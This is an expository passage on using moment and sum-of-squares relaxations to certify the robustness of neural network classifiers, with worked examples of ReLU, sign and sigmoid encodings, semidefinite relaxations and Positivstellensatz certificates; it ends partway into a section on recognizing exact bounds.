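# Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies for neural network verification

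## Network verification written as polynomial optimization

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, not only the ones tested. The usual case is an image classifier. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can change the classifier's answer, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. A search may find such examples, but failing to find any does not show that there are none. A verifier is a program that tries to prove whether the set contains any.

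One family of verifiers uses polynomial optimization, which means minimizing a polynomial over the points that satisfy finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. Many networks can be described exactly in this form, including those built from the ReLU, a very common activation function. The resulting problem is usually too hard to solve directly. Around 2000, Jean-Bernard Lasserre and Pablo Parrilo showed how to replace such a problem with a sequence of convex problems, now known as the moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy. Each step of the sequence gives a lower bound on the true minimum, and under mild conditions the bounds converge to it, but later steps require far more computation than early ones. The usefulness of the bounds for verifying a network depends first on how accurately the polynomials describe it.

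### What a verifier must prove

A feed-forward network computes in layers. Write x⁰ for the input vector. Each layer applies an affine map to the output of the layer before, and then a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, to every coordinate:

zⁱ = Wⁱxⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ,  xⁱ = φ(zⁱ),  for i = 1, …, L.

Training fixes the weights W and biases b, so they are constants in the verification problem. In a classifier, a final affine map turns xᴸ into one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score.

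*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) states the general problem as checking whether every input in a bounded domain C produces an output with property P. For robustness, C is the box of inputs x⁰ whose coordinates each differ from those of a known input x̄ by at most ε, and P is that the label stays the same.

We can verify this property by minimizing the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The margin is a linear function of the last layer xᴸ, plus a constant. If its minimum over the box is positive, no input in the box makes the network score that rival as high as the correct class. A classifier with ten classes needs nine such minimizations, one for each rival. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) equivalently maximizes the rival's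 advantage, which is the margin with the opposite sign.

Other safety properties can be written the same way. In *Sparse polynomial optimisation for neural network verification*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023) take the safe outputs to be a polytope, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and pose a separate optimization problem for each face. Verifying that a controller keeps a steering angle between two limits therefore requires two problems.

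The exact minimum is too hard to compute for most networks, so a verifier often computes a lower bound instead. It does this by solving a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every point the original allows and perhaps some others. Allowing more points can't raise the minimum, so if the relaxation's minimum is 0.3, the true smallest margin is at least 0.3 and the proof is complete. A verifier whose bound never exceeds the true minimum is sound.

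A negative bound is inconclusive. If the relaxation returns −0.3, the box may contain an adversarial example, or the lowest value may occur at one of the extra points, which no input produces. An attack that finds a misclassified input in the box proves that the network is not robust there, while a tighter relaxation may raise the bound above zero and prove that it is. Higher levels of the hierarchy are useful for inputs where neither has happened yet.

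### Polynomial problems and semidefinite programs

A polynomial optimization problem minimizes a polynomial f(x) subject to finitely many constraints of the form gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0, where the gᵢ and hⱼ are also polynomials. The points that satisfy the constraints form a semialgebraic set, meaning a set described by polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, the unit disk is the set of points with 1 − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0. When no polynomial has degree above two, the problem is a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP). Polynomial optimization is NP-hard in general, even at degree two.

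A semidefinite program is much more tractable. It minimizes a linear function of the entries of an unknown symmetric matrix M, subject to linear equations (linear inequalities reduce to these) and to the requirement that M be positive semidefinite, meaning vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. This requirement is convex, and interior-point methods solve such programs to a prescribed accuracy in polynomial time.

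*Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) uses a small example to show how a good relaxation tightens a bound. The task is to minimize 1/3 + x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² over the unit disk. A crude method replaces the disk with the square [−1, 1]² and bounds each term separately. The squared terms are at least 0 and the cross term is at least −2, so the lower bound is −5/3. (The book prints −4/3, apparently a slip.) The first semidefinite program of the hierarchy gives the exact minimum, 1/3, because it handles the three terms together as (x₁ + x₂)². The crude bound is loose because it lets the terms take values that they cannot take at the same time. Network verification methods that use little computation lose accuracy in the same way.

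The same set can have several polynomial descriptions, and the choice among them affects the relaxation. An input range l ≤ x ≤ u can be written as two linear inequalities or as the single quadratic inequality (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0. Raghunathan and colleagues use the quadratic form. Their relaxation treats x² as an unknown separate from x, and the quadratic inequality bounds this unknown from above, while the two linear inequalities do not.

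### The ReLU, exactly

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function y = max(z, 0). It has a kink at zero, so no single polynomial equals it. Three polynomial constraints nevertheless describe it completely:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The equation leaves two candidates, y = 0 and y = z. If z is negative, y = z violates y ≥ 0, so only y = 0 remains, and it satisfies y ≥ z. If z is positive, y = 0 violates y ≥ z, so only y = z remains, and it satisfies y ≥ 0. If z = 0, the two candidates coincide. The constraints therefore admit exactly one value of y for every z, namely max(0, z). *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) and Newton and Papachristodoulou use the same three constraints.

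Only neurons that can switch on or off within the box are hard. For the others, a single linear equation can replace the three constraints. Interval arithmetic quickly gives a range for each z. The lower end uses the smallest value of each incoming variable with a positive weight and the largest value of each one with a negative weight, and the upper end uses the reverse. If the whole range is below zero, the neuron is off throughout the box and the equation is y = 0. If the whole range is above zero, the equation is y = z.

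A network with two neurons shows the complete translation. Raghunathan and colleagues use the pair y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to compare relaxations. To make it a classifier, let the rival class have the score y₁ + y₂ and let the correct class have the constant score 2.5, supplied by a bias. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1. The verification problem is then to minimize 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ over the four variables x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, subject to

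- x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1, for the input box;
- y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ and y₁(y₁ − x₁ − x₂) = 0, for the first neuron;
- y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and y₂(y₂ − x₁ + x₂) = 0, for the second.

This problem is small enough to solve by hand by checking each on/off pattern of the two neurons. With both neurons on, y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. With only the first on, the sum is x₁ + x₂, and with only the second on, it is x₁ − x₂. Both are also at most 2. With both off, the sum is zero. The smallest margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the network is robust on the box. Checking every pattern does not scale, because a network with 100 switching neurons can have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

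The translation itself scales well. Each neuron adds one variable and three constraints of degree at most two. Depth does not raise the degree because each layer's outputs are separate variables, rather than expressions substituted into the next layer. Raghunathan and colleagues test a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons. Its encoding has 1,134 variables, 1,050 neuron constraints and 784 box constraints.

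### Derivatives and signs

Some verifiers bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change in a chosen norm. A small constant means that no small perturbation can move the scores far. For a ReLU network the constant depends on the derivatives of the neurons, and these are also semialgebraic. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, describe the derivative v of the ReLU at z by

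v(v − 1) = 0,  (v − 1/2)z ≥ 0.

The equation restricts v to 0 or 1. The inequality requires v ≥ 1/2 when z is positive, so v = 1, and v ≤ 1/2 when z is negative, so v = 0. At z = 0 the inequality holds for any v, so v can be either 0 or 1. This matches the definition Chen and colleagues adopt, in which the generalized derivative at the kink is {0, 1}.

For one hidden layer with score cᵀReLU(Ax + b), the gradient is Aᵀdiag(v)c. If the size of a perturbation is its largest coordinate change, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum is the maximum of tᵀAᵀdiag(v)c over extra variables t with tᵢ² ≤ 1 for each coordinate i. The task is then a polynomial maximization problem, and a relaxation gives an upper bound on the maximum. The objective has degree two for one hidden layer and gains one degree with each further layer, while the margin stays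 linear.

Because the derivative at a ReLU's kink is not fixed, the polynomial problem can overestimate the smallest Lipschitz constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. But at x = 0 both neurons are at their kinks, both derivatives may equal 1, and the chain rule adds them to give a slope of 2, which is the exact maximum of the polynomial problem. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem's maximum is always a valid Lipschitz constant on a convex input set, so the method is still sound.

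The paper compares its formulation with an earlier one that only requires 0 ≤ v ≤ 1. The earlier formulation also covers activation functions with no polynomial description, but it drops the link between v and z. As a result, two neurons can both have slope 1 even if no input activates them together.

Binarized networks replace the ReLU by the sign function, and their weights are −1, 0 or 1. They need little memory and suit small devices. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, encode a = sign(b) by

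a² = 1,  ab ≥ 0.

The equation makes a either 1 or −1, and the inequality makes its sign agree with that of b. When b = 0, both values again satisfy the constraints, although the network outputs only one of them. Yang and colleagues therefore state the encoding as a one-way implication, that a true sign satisfies the constraints. The encoded problem may admit a few states that the network never reaches, all with some neuron exactly at its threshold. These extra states can lower the minimum but not raise it, so a positive lower bound still proves robustness. The margin remains linear and the constraints quadratic. Each hidden neuron needs two constraints, compared with three for ReLU, not counting those that Yang and colleagues add to tighten the relaxation.

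Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, can be encoded in the same way as the ReLU. The constraints y ≥ a, y ≥ b and (y − a)(y − b) = 0 hold exactly when y = max(a, b), and setting b = 0 gives the ReLU. For a pool of four values, the corresponding product has degree four, but taking maxima in pairs keeps the degree at two and adds two variables. Polynomial activations such as y = z² are already polynomial equations and need no inequalities. An encoder could even eliminate all the hidden variables and write the output as one polynomial in the input, though its degree doubles with each layer of squares. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) studies networks that are themselves polynomials and instead bounds the second derivatives of the verification objective layer by layer.

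### Sigmoid and tanh, enclosed

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the hyperbolic tangent are harder for polynomial methods than a function with a kink, even though they are smooth. If finitely many polynomial constraints described the curve y = sigmoid(x) exactly, then x and y would satisfy a polynomial equation along the curve. A function that satisfies such an equation can approach a limit only at the rate of some power of x. The sigmoid approaches 1 exponentially fast, so no such equation exists, and the same argument rules out tanh. An encoder can still enclose the curve in a semialgebraic region.

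Newton and Papachristodoulou build the region from sectors. A sector is the area between two crossing lines. If the activation function has the value λ at zero and its curve stays between the lines αx + λ and βx + λ, then

(φ(x) − αx − λ)(βx + λ − φ(x)) ≥ 0

for all x. To the right of the crossing point the curve lies above the first line and below the second, and to the left the roles swap, so the product is never negative. For the sigmoid, λ is 0.5, and the sector runs from the flat line of slope 0 to the tangent of slope 0.25:

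(φ − 0.5)(0.25x + 0.5 − φ) ≥ 0.

Newton and Papachristodoulou call this bound very conservative. For example, if interval arithmetic shows that x lies between −4 and 4, then φ is at most 0.982. At x = 3 the sigmoid equals 0.953, but the sector and the interval bound together allow every value from 0.5 to 0.982.

Two sectors do much better. Choose a point x_m to the right of zero and let both lines of the first sector cross on the curve at x_m. The steeper line is the one that also touches the curve further left, at a point a₁ where the slope of the curve equals the slope of the connecting line:

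φ(a₁)(1 − φ(a₁)) = (φ(x_m) − φ(a₁))/(x_m − a₁).

This equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer solves it at once. The flatter line joins the crossing point to the curve at one edge of the range that interval arithmetic gives. The second sector is the mirror image, with its crossing point at −x_m. With x_m = 1 and the same range from −4 to 4, the slopes are about 0.084 and 0.236. At x = 3, the two sectors and the interval bound limit the output to between 0.898 and 0.982. This band is less than a fifth as wide as before, but the number of sector inequalities doubles.

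An encoding can use more than two sectors for an activation function. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019), for example, shows tanh inside the intersection of three. An encoding can also constrain the slope between any two neurons, since the sigmoid rises by at most a quarter of the difference between their inputs. Newton and Papachristodoulou omit these slope constraints because n neurons form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the pairs link layers that otherwise share no constraint.

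An enclosure, like a relaxation, is sound because it only adds points. But the added points limit what the hierarchy can prove. Suppose that interval arithmetic overestimated the range of x for the neuron above, and that inputs in the box can push x only up to 3. The output then never exceeds 0.953, so the statement "the output stays below 0.97" is true. However, the enclosed problem contains the point x = 3, φ = 0.982, which violates the statement, so no relaxation of that problem can prove it at any order. A fully converged hierarchy gives the exact minimum for the enclosure, which may be well below the minimum for the network. Raising the order cannot close this gap, but more sectors, tighter ranges or a subdivision of the input box can.

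For ReLU networks, the margin problem has no such gap. Any looseness in the bound comes from relaxing the polynomial problem, and a higher relaxation order can in principle remove it.

### The first-order relaxation

In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues applied the first step of the hierarchy to ReLU networks, using a method for quadratic problems that goes back to Naum Shor. The method collects the number 1, the inputs and all the neuron outputs in one vector v and forms the matrix P = vvᵀ, whose entries include the variables and all products of two variables. Every constraint in the encoding is quadratic, so each becomes linear in the entries of P, and so does the margin. The remaining difficulty is the requirement that P be a vector times its own transpose, that is, a positive semidefinite matrix of rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps positive semidefiniteness, which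 gives a semidefinite program.

The semidefinite program's main competitor is a linear program that encloses each ReLU in a triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y at or below the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range of z. For a single neuron, the triangle is tighter. With several neurons, the semidefinite program can be tighter because it holds all the products in one matrix, which prevents the neurons from varying independently. For one hidden layer with m neurons, d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear program's bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2, while with high probability the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m and d both equal n, the linear program's bound grows at least as fast as n², while the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n¹·⁵.

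On the four-layer digit network, with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 test images, the linear program certified none of the images and the semidefinite program certified 82%. A gradient-based attack fooled the network on 9%. The remaining 9% are undecided, because both the attack and the proof failed. These results depend on the interval bounds for the hidden layers. The other constraints in the exact problem already imply these bounds, but without them the relaxation left more than 90% of the images uncertified.

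The two-neuron network shows where the remaining looseness comes from. Write E[y₁] for the matrix entry that stands for y₁, E[y₁²] for the entry that stands for its square, and so on, as if the entries were averages. Put a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. The first neuron's equation becomes E[y₁²] = E[y₁a], which rearranges to E[(y₁ − a/2)²] = E[a²]/4. In a positive semidefinite matrix, as with true averages, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the square. Hence

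E[y₁] ≤ E[a]/2 + √E[a²]/2,

and the same holds for y₂ with b in place of a. Adding the two gives at most E[x₁] + (√E[a²] + √E[b²])/2. The box makes E[x₁] at most 1 and E[a²] + E[b²] at most 4, so the total is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414. A suitable matrix attains this value. The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2, and the triangles allow 3.

When the correct class has a constant score of 2.5, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, which is too weak to prove robustness, while the semidefinite relaxation gives 0.086, which is enough. If the constant score is lowered to 2.2, the network is still robust, with a smallest margin of 0.2, but the semidefinite bound drops to −0.214 and no longer proves it.

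The entries of the matrix that attains 2.414 are averages over two equally likely cases, x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1, with x₁ = 1 in both. In the first case y₁ is 1.707 where the ReLU would give 2, and in the second it is 0.707 where the ReLU would give 0. The product y₁(y₁ − x₁ − x₂) should be zero in each case, but it is −0.5 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The first-order relaxation requires only that its average be zero, which holds because the two errors cancel. If the product is multiplied by x₂ before averaging, the errors no longer cancel, and the average is −0.5 instead of zero. Conditions of this kind involve products of three or more variables, which P does not contain. The higher orders of the hierarchy add them.

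## Moment relaxations and sum-of-squares certificates

At order d, the hierarchy imposes every condition of this kind that involves products of at most 2d variables. Magron and Wang trace its usual form to Jean-Bernard Lasserre's *Global Optimization with Polynomials and the Problem of Moments* (2001), which starts from probability distributions. Pablo Parrilo arrived at closely related programs by searching for algebraic proofs that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution. The two constructions are dual, and no value reached in the maximization that comes from proofs exceeds any value reached in the minimization that comes from distributions.

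### From points to pseudo-moments

Let K be the set of points x with gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0 for all i and j, and let f_min be the smallest value of f on K. Minimizing the average of f over all probability distributions on K also gives f_min. A distribution that puts all its weight on a minimizer has average f_min, and no distribution has a lower average, because f is at least f_min everywhere on K. The new problem is linear in the distribution, so every local minimum is global, even when K is nonconvex. However, the unknown is now a distribution, which has infinitely many degrees of freedom.

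The average of f depends only on the averages of its monomials, which are moments of the distribution. For f = x₁x₂, for example, it is the moment E[x₁x₂]. We can therefore take the list of moments as the unknown instead of the distribution. If K is bounded, the full infinite list determines the distribution, so this step loses nothing either. The hard part is deciding which lists of numbers are the moments of some distribution on K.

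The hierarchy replaces that question by finitely many necessary conditions. Given a list of numbers E[xᵅ], one for each monomial xᵅ, extend E to polynomials by linearity, so that E[3x₁² − x₂] means 3E[x₁²] − E[x₂]. If the numbers are true moments of a distribution on K, then E[p] is the average of p, and it follows that

- E[1] = 1;
- E[p²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p;
- E[gᵢp²] ≥ 0 for every p and every inequality gᵢ ≥ 0;
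- E[hⱼq] = 0 for every polynomial q and every equation hⱼ = 0.

Pseudo-moments of order d are numbers that satisfy each of these conditions in which every product has degree at most 2d. They need not be the moments of any distribution.

Each condition on squares applies to infinitely many polynomials p, but we can write it as a condition on a single matrix. The moment matrix M(d) has a row and a column for every monomial of degree at most d, and its entry in row u and column w is E[uw]. If the vector c holds the coefficients of p, then cᵀM(d)c = E[p²]. So E[p²] ≥ 0 for every p of degree at most d exactly when M(d) is positive semidefinite.

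The localizing matrix of an inequality g ≥ 0 has the entry E[guw] in row u and column w, where u and w run over the monomials of degree at most d − ⌈deg(g)/2⌉, so that guw has degree at most 2d. This matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when E[gp²] ≥ 0 for every polynomial p within the same degree bound as u and w. Its entries are still linear in the pseudo-moments. For g = x₁ − x₁², the entry in row u = 1 and column w = x₂ is E[x₁x₂] − E[x₁²x₂].

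### The program of order d

The order-d moment relaxation minimizes E[f] over all pseudo-moments of order d. The moment matrix and the localizing matrices must be positive semidefinite, and the remaining conditions are linear equations, so the relaxation is a semidefinite program. Evaluating each monomial at any point of K gives feasible pseudo-moments, so the optimal value ρ(d) satisfies ρ(d) ≤ f_min. Discarding the entries of degree above 2d turns pseudo-moments of order d + 1 into pseudo-moments of order d, so the bounds never get worse as d grows.

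For quadratic problems, d = 1 gives Shor's relaxation. The monomials of degree at most one are 1 and the variables, so M(1) is the matrix P from the first-order relaxation. The localizing matrix of a linear or quadratic inequality g ≥ 0 is 1 × 1, so requiring it to be positive semidefinite gives the linear condition E[g] ≥ 0.

Authors differ slightly in how they treat linear equations, such as y = z for a neuron that stays on throughout the box. Yang and colleagues allow any multiplier that keeps the product within degree 2d, which at order one gives E[(y − z)x] = 0 for every variable x. Magron and Wang handle equations through localizing matrices, which at order one gives only E[y − z] = 0.

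At order two, the relaxation requires each ReLU equation y(y − z) = 0 to hold on average after multiplication by any monomial of degree at most two. One of these conditions rules out the matrix that attained 2.414 in the two-neuron network. The inequality y ≥ 0 gives only E[y] ≥ 0 at order one, but at order two it gives E[yp²] ≥ 0 for every linear polynomial p.

A problem from Magron and Wang is small enough to show pseudo-moments in full. Minimize x₁x₂ over the square [0, 1]², described by x₁(1 − x₁) ≥ 0 and x₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0. The minimum is 0, yet the order-one relaxation admits this moment matrix:

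| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **x₁** | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/8 |
| **x₂** | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/4 |

For p = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ it gives

E[p²] = (c₀ + c₁/4 + c₂/4)² + (3/16)(c₁ − c₂)²,

which is never negative. Both constraints also hold on average, since E[x₁] − E[x₁²] = 0 and likewise for x₂. But no distribution on the square has E[x₁x₂] = −1/8, because x₁x₂ is never negative there.

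These numbers are infeasible at order two. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, the whole row is zero. The first diagonal entry of the localizing matrix of x₁(1 − x₁) is zero, so the entry in the first row and column x₂ is also zero, which gives E[x₁²x₂] = E[x₁x₂] = −1/8. The localizing matrix of x₂(1 − x₂) requires E[x₁²x₂] − E[x₁²x₂²] ≥ 0, so E[x₁²x₂²] ≤ −1/8. But the moment matrix requires E[x₁²x₂²] ≥ 0, because x₁²x₂² is a square.

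### Certificates from the dual program

The minimum of f on K is also the largest number t for which f − t is nonnegative on K. Checking nonnegativity on K is as hard as the original problem, so the dual program looks for an identity that makes it obvious:

f − t = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ + τ₁h₁ + … + τₖhₖ.

Here each σ is a sum of squares of polynomials (SOS), and each τ is an arbitrary polynomial. At a point of K, every term σᵢgᵢ is nonnegative because both factors are, and every term τⱼhⱼ is zero whatever the sign of τⱼ, so f ≥ t. The order-d SOS program maximizes t over all such identities in which no term has degree above 2d.

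We can link the identity to the moment program by applying E to both sides, using any pseudo-moments of order d. The left side becomes E[f] − t. On the right, E[σ₀] and every E[σᵢgᵢ] are nonnegative and every E[τⱼhⱼ] is zero, because these are the conditions that define pseudo-moments. So t ≤ E[f] for every such identity and all pseudo-moments of order d, which is weak duality. Laurent (2008), in *Sums of Squares, Moment Matrices and Optimization over Polynomials*, also gives a standard sufficient condition for the two optimal values to be equal, which is that one program has a feasible point where its semidefinite matrices are positive definite and the other program is feasible.

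For x₁x₂ on the square, Magron and Wang give the identity

x₁x₂ + 1/8 = ½(x₁ + x₂ − ½)² + ½x₁(1 − x₁) + ½x₂(1 − x₂).

It proves that x₁x₂ ≥ −1/8 on the square. The pseudo-moments in the table attain the same value, so by weak duality −1/8 is exactly the order-one bound.

The two-neuron network has a certificate of the same kind. With a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ as before, and a constant score of 2.5 for the correct class, the margin satisfies

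2.5 − y₁ − y₂ = (3/2 − √2)
 + ½(1 − x₁)² + (1/√2)(y₁ − a/2 − 1/√2)² + (1/√2)(y₂ − b/2 − 1/√2)²
 + ((2 + √2)/4)(1 − x₁²) + (√2/4)(1 − x₂²)
 − (1/√2)y₁(y₁ − a) − (1/√2)y₂(y₂ − b).

The second line is a sum of squares, the third is nonnegative on the input box, and the fourth is zero because of the ReLU equations. The identity therefore proves the bound of 0.086 that the first-order relaxation gave. Anyone can check this proof of robustness by expanding the right side, without trusting the software that found it. The proof does not use the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, so the first-order bound for this network needs only the box constraints and the two ReLU equations.

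Any identity of this form proves that its t is a lower bound, even if t is far from optimal. If a solver stops early with a feasible dual point, the bound is therefore still valid, though weaker than it could have been. In the moment program, feasible pseudo-moments that are not optimal prove nothing about the network, because their value E[f] is above ρ(d) and may also be above the true minimum.

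Solvers work in floating-point arithmetic, so their identities hold only up to a small leftover polynomial r. If we rescale the variables so that their interval bounds become [−1, 1], no monomial exceeds 1 in absolute value on the rescaled box, so r is at least minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Subtracting that sum from t gives a rigorous bound, provided that the multipliers σ are exactly sums of squares.

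### Gram matrices

A semidefinite program can search over sums of squares because each one corresponds to a positive semidefinite matrix. Let v be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. A polynomial σ of degree at most 2d is a sum of squares exactly when σ = vᵀQv for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, called a Gram matrix of σ. If σ is a sum of squares of polynomials uᵀv, then the sum of the matrices uuᵀ is such a Q. Conversely, any positive semidefinite Q is a sum of matrices uuᵀ, so vᵀQv is the sum of the squares (uᵀv)².

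Laurent works through the example x⁴ + 2x³y + 3x²y² + 2xy³ + 2y⁴. All its terms have degree four, so the monomials x², xy and y² suffice for v. Most entries of Q follow at once from the coefficients. The coefficient of x⁴, for instance, can come only from x² times x². But x²y² arises both as (xy)² and as x² times y², so one number c remains free:

| | x² | xy | y² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x²** | 1 | 1 | c |
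| **xy** | 1 | 3 − 2c | 1 |
| **y²** | c | 1 | 2 |

This matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when c lies between −1 and 1. Setting c = −1 gives the decomposition (x² + xy − y²)² + (y² + 2xy)², and c = 0 gives one with three squares. Larger problems have many free parameters, and the solver searches for values that make the matrix positive semidefinite.

In the order-d SOS program, the unknowns are t, the coefficients of the multipliers τ, and one Gram matrix for each σ. Each monomial must have the same coefficient on both sides of the identity, which gives one linear equation per monomial. The Gram matrix of σ₀ has the same rows and columns as the moment matrix, and the Gram matrix of σᵢ has the same rows and columns as the localizing matrix of gᵢ.

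Requiring a sum of squares is more demanding than requiring nonnegativity. David Hilbert showed at the end of the nineteenth century that the two agree only for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree two, and polynomials of degree four in two variables. The best-known polynomial that separates them is due to Theodore Motzkin:

x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 3) + 1.

Its minimum over the whole plane is 0, attained at the four points (±1, ±1). Laurent shows that subtracting a constant t from the polynomial never gives a sum of squares, however negative t is. The unconstrained SOS bound is therefore −∞ at every order. Verification problems avoid this difficulty because their inputs come from a bounded set, and the constraints defining that set supply further terms for the identity.

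### Putinar, Schmüdgen and Stengle

Certificates of the form above may not exist within a given degree bound, or at any degree. Three theorems give conditions under which they exist. The theorems differ in which products of constraints the identity may contain.

Mihai Putinar proved in *Positive Polynomials on Compact Semi-algebraic Sets* (1993) that every polynomial strictly positive on K has a certificate σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ, plus multiples of any equations, with no need for products of constraints. The theorem assumes that the description of K is Archimedean, which means that for some number N the polynomial N − x₁² − … − xₙ² has such a certificate. Laurent points out that this depends on the inequalities chosen to describe K, since one description of a bounded set may be Archimedean and another not. If we know a ball that contains K, we can make the description Archimedean by adding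 the redundant constraint N − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0. For a network, interval arithmetic provides a suitable N.

Konrad Schmüdgen's theorem requires only that K be compact, that is, closed and bounded. In return, the certificate may use products of the inequalities, each with its own SOS multiplier. With two inequalities it has the form

σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + σ₁₂g₁g₂,

and with m inequalities it has 2ᵐ terms. The digit network with 350 neurons has 784 inequalities for the box and two for each neuron, or 1,484 in total. Even if we allowed only products of two, there would be about 1.1 million of them. Lasserre's hierarchy therefore uses Putinar's form.

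Products can nevertheless shorten a proof considerably. On the square, with g₁ = x₁(1 − x₁) and g₂ = x₂(1 − x₂), each variable equals its square plus its constraint. Multiplying x₁ = x₁² + g₁ by x₂ = x₂² + g₂ gives

x₁x₂ = x₁²x₂² + x₂²g₁ + x₁²g₂ + g₁g₂,

which proves the exact bound 0 in degree four. Without the product g₁g₂, no certificate of any degree proves it. Suppose that x₁x₂ = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂. On the edge x₁ = 0 the left side and g₁ are both zero, so σ₀ and σ₂g₂, which are nonnegative there, must vanish as well. A sum of squares that vanishes when x₁ = 0 is divisible by x₁². So x₁² divides σ₀ and σ₂, and by the same argument on the edge x₂ = 0, x₂² divides σ₀ and σ₁. Then no term on the right contains the monomial x₁x₂, which is a contradiction. This does not conflict with Putinar's theorem, because x₁x₂ is zero at some points of the square and the theorem requires a strictly positive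 polynomial. It does apply to x₁x₂ + ε for every ε > 0, so the product-free bounds approach 0 without reaching it.

Gilbert Stengle's theorem, known as the Positivstellensatz, is about whether a set is empty. It says that the system g₁ ≥ 0, …, gₘ ≥ 0, h₁ = 0, …, hₖ = 0 has no real solution if and only if −1 equals a sum of SOS multiples of products of the gᵢ, plus arbitrary multiples of the hⱼ. The empty product counts as 1, so a free SOS term is included. At a solution, the right side would be nonnegative, which −1 is not. The theorem does not require K to be bounded. (In its version with equations, Laurent's survey prints the multipliers of the hⱼ as sums of squares too, apparently a slip. The equation x² + 1 = 0 has no real solution, and the proof −1 = x² − (x² + 1) needs the multiplier −1.)

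A verifier can use Stengle's theorem by adding the condition −f ≥ 0, where f is the margin, to the network constraints and proving that no point satisfies them all. A positive lower bound t from the hierarchy already gives such a proof. Moving f to the other side of the identity and dividing by t expresses −1 as a combination of the constraints in which −f has the constant multiplier 1/t. Stengle's form is more general because this multiplier may be any sum of squares.

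If we replace the threshold 0 with a number γ to be optimized, then γ multiplies the unknown coefficients of the output condition's SOS multiplier, and the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. Newton and Papachristodoulou avoid this by fixing that multiplier at 1, so that γ appears linearly. They obtain a sequence of tests by raising the degrees of the other multipliers.

Newton and Papachristodoulou state the emptiness theorem itself too strongly. The cone in their definition contains only the terms sᵢgᵢ, without products and without a free SOS term, and they claim that −1 belongs to this cone plus multiples of the equations whenever the set is empty. A counterexample, adapted from one of Laurent's, is the system

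x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, −xy − 1 ≥ 0.

The system x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, −xy − 1 ≥ 0 has no solution, because xy can't be both nonnegative and at most −1. If we can multiply constraints together, the identity xy + (−xy − 1) = −1 proves this. Without products of constraints, no sum-of-squares proof exists, even if we add the free SOS term σ₀. Suppose that −1 = σ₀ + σ₁x + σ₂y + σ₃(−xy − 1), where each σᵢ is a sum of squares, and order the monomials by their power of x and then by their power of y. The highest term of a nonzero sum of squares has even powers and a positive coefficient. The highest terms of the four summands, when nonzero, therefore have the parities (even, even), (odd, even), (even, odd) and (odd, odd), so they can't cancel one another. The highest term of the whole sum is −1, which has even powers, so it must be the highest term of σ₀. This is a contradiction, because the highest term of σ₀ has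 a positive coefficient.

The error invalidates the guarantee that a certificate always exists, but the paper's bounds remain sound. Any certificate without products is still a valid proof, and the paper's optimization program does include products.

Products become unnecessary once the description is Archimedean. Every polynomial is positive on an empty set, including the constant −1, so Putinar's theorem applied to −1 gives a product-free proof of emptiness. In the example, adding the disk constraint 1 − x² − y² ≥ 0 is enough:

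−1 = (x + y)² + 2(−xy − 1) + (1 − x² − y²).

With a larger disk a product-free proof still exists, though it may need a higher degree.

### Recognizing an exact bound

Suppose a solver returns optimal pseudo-moments for order d. If they are the true moments of a distribution on K, then ρ(d) is the average of f under that distribution and can't be below f_min. Since ρ(d) is never above f_min either, the bound is exact. The ranks of the moment matrices can show when this happens.

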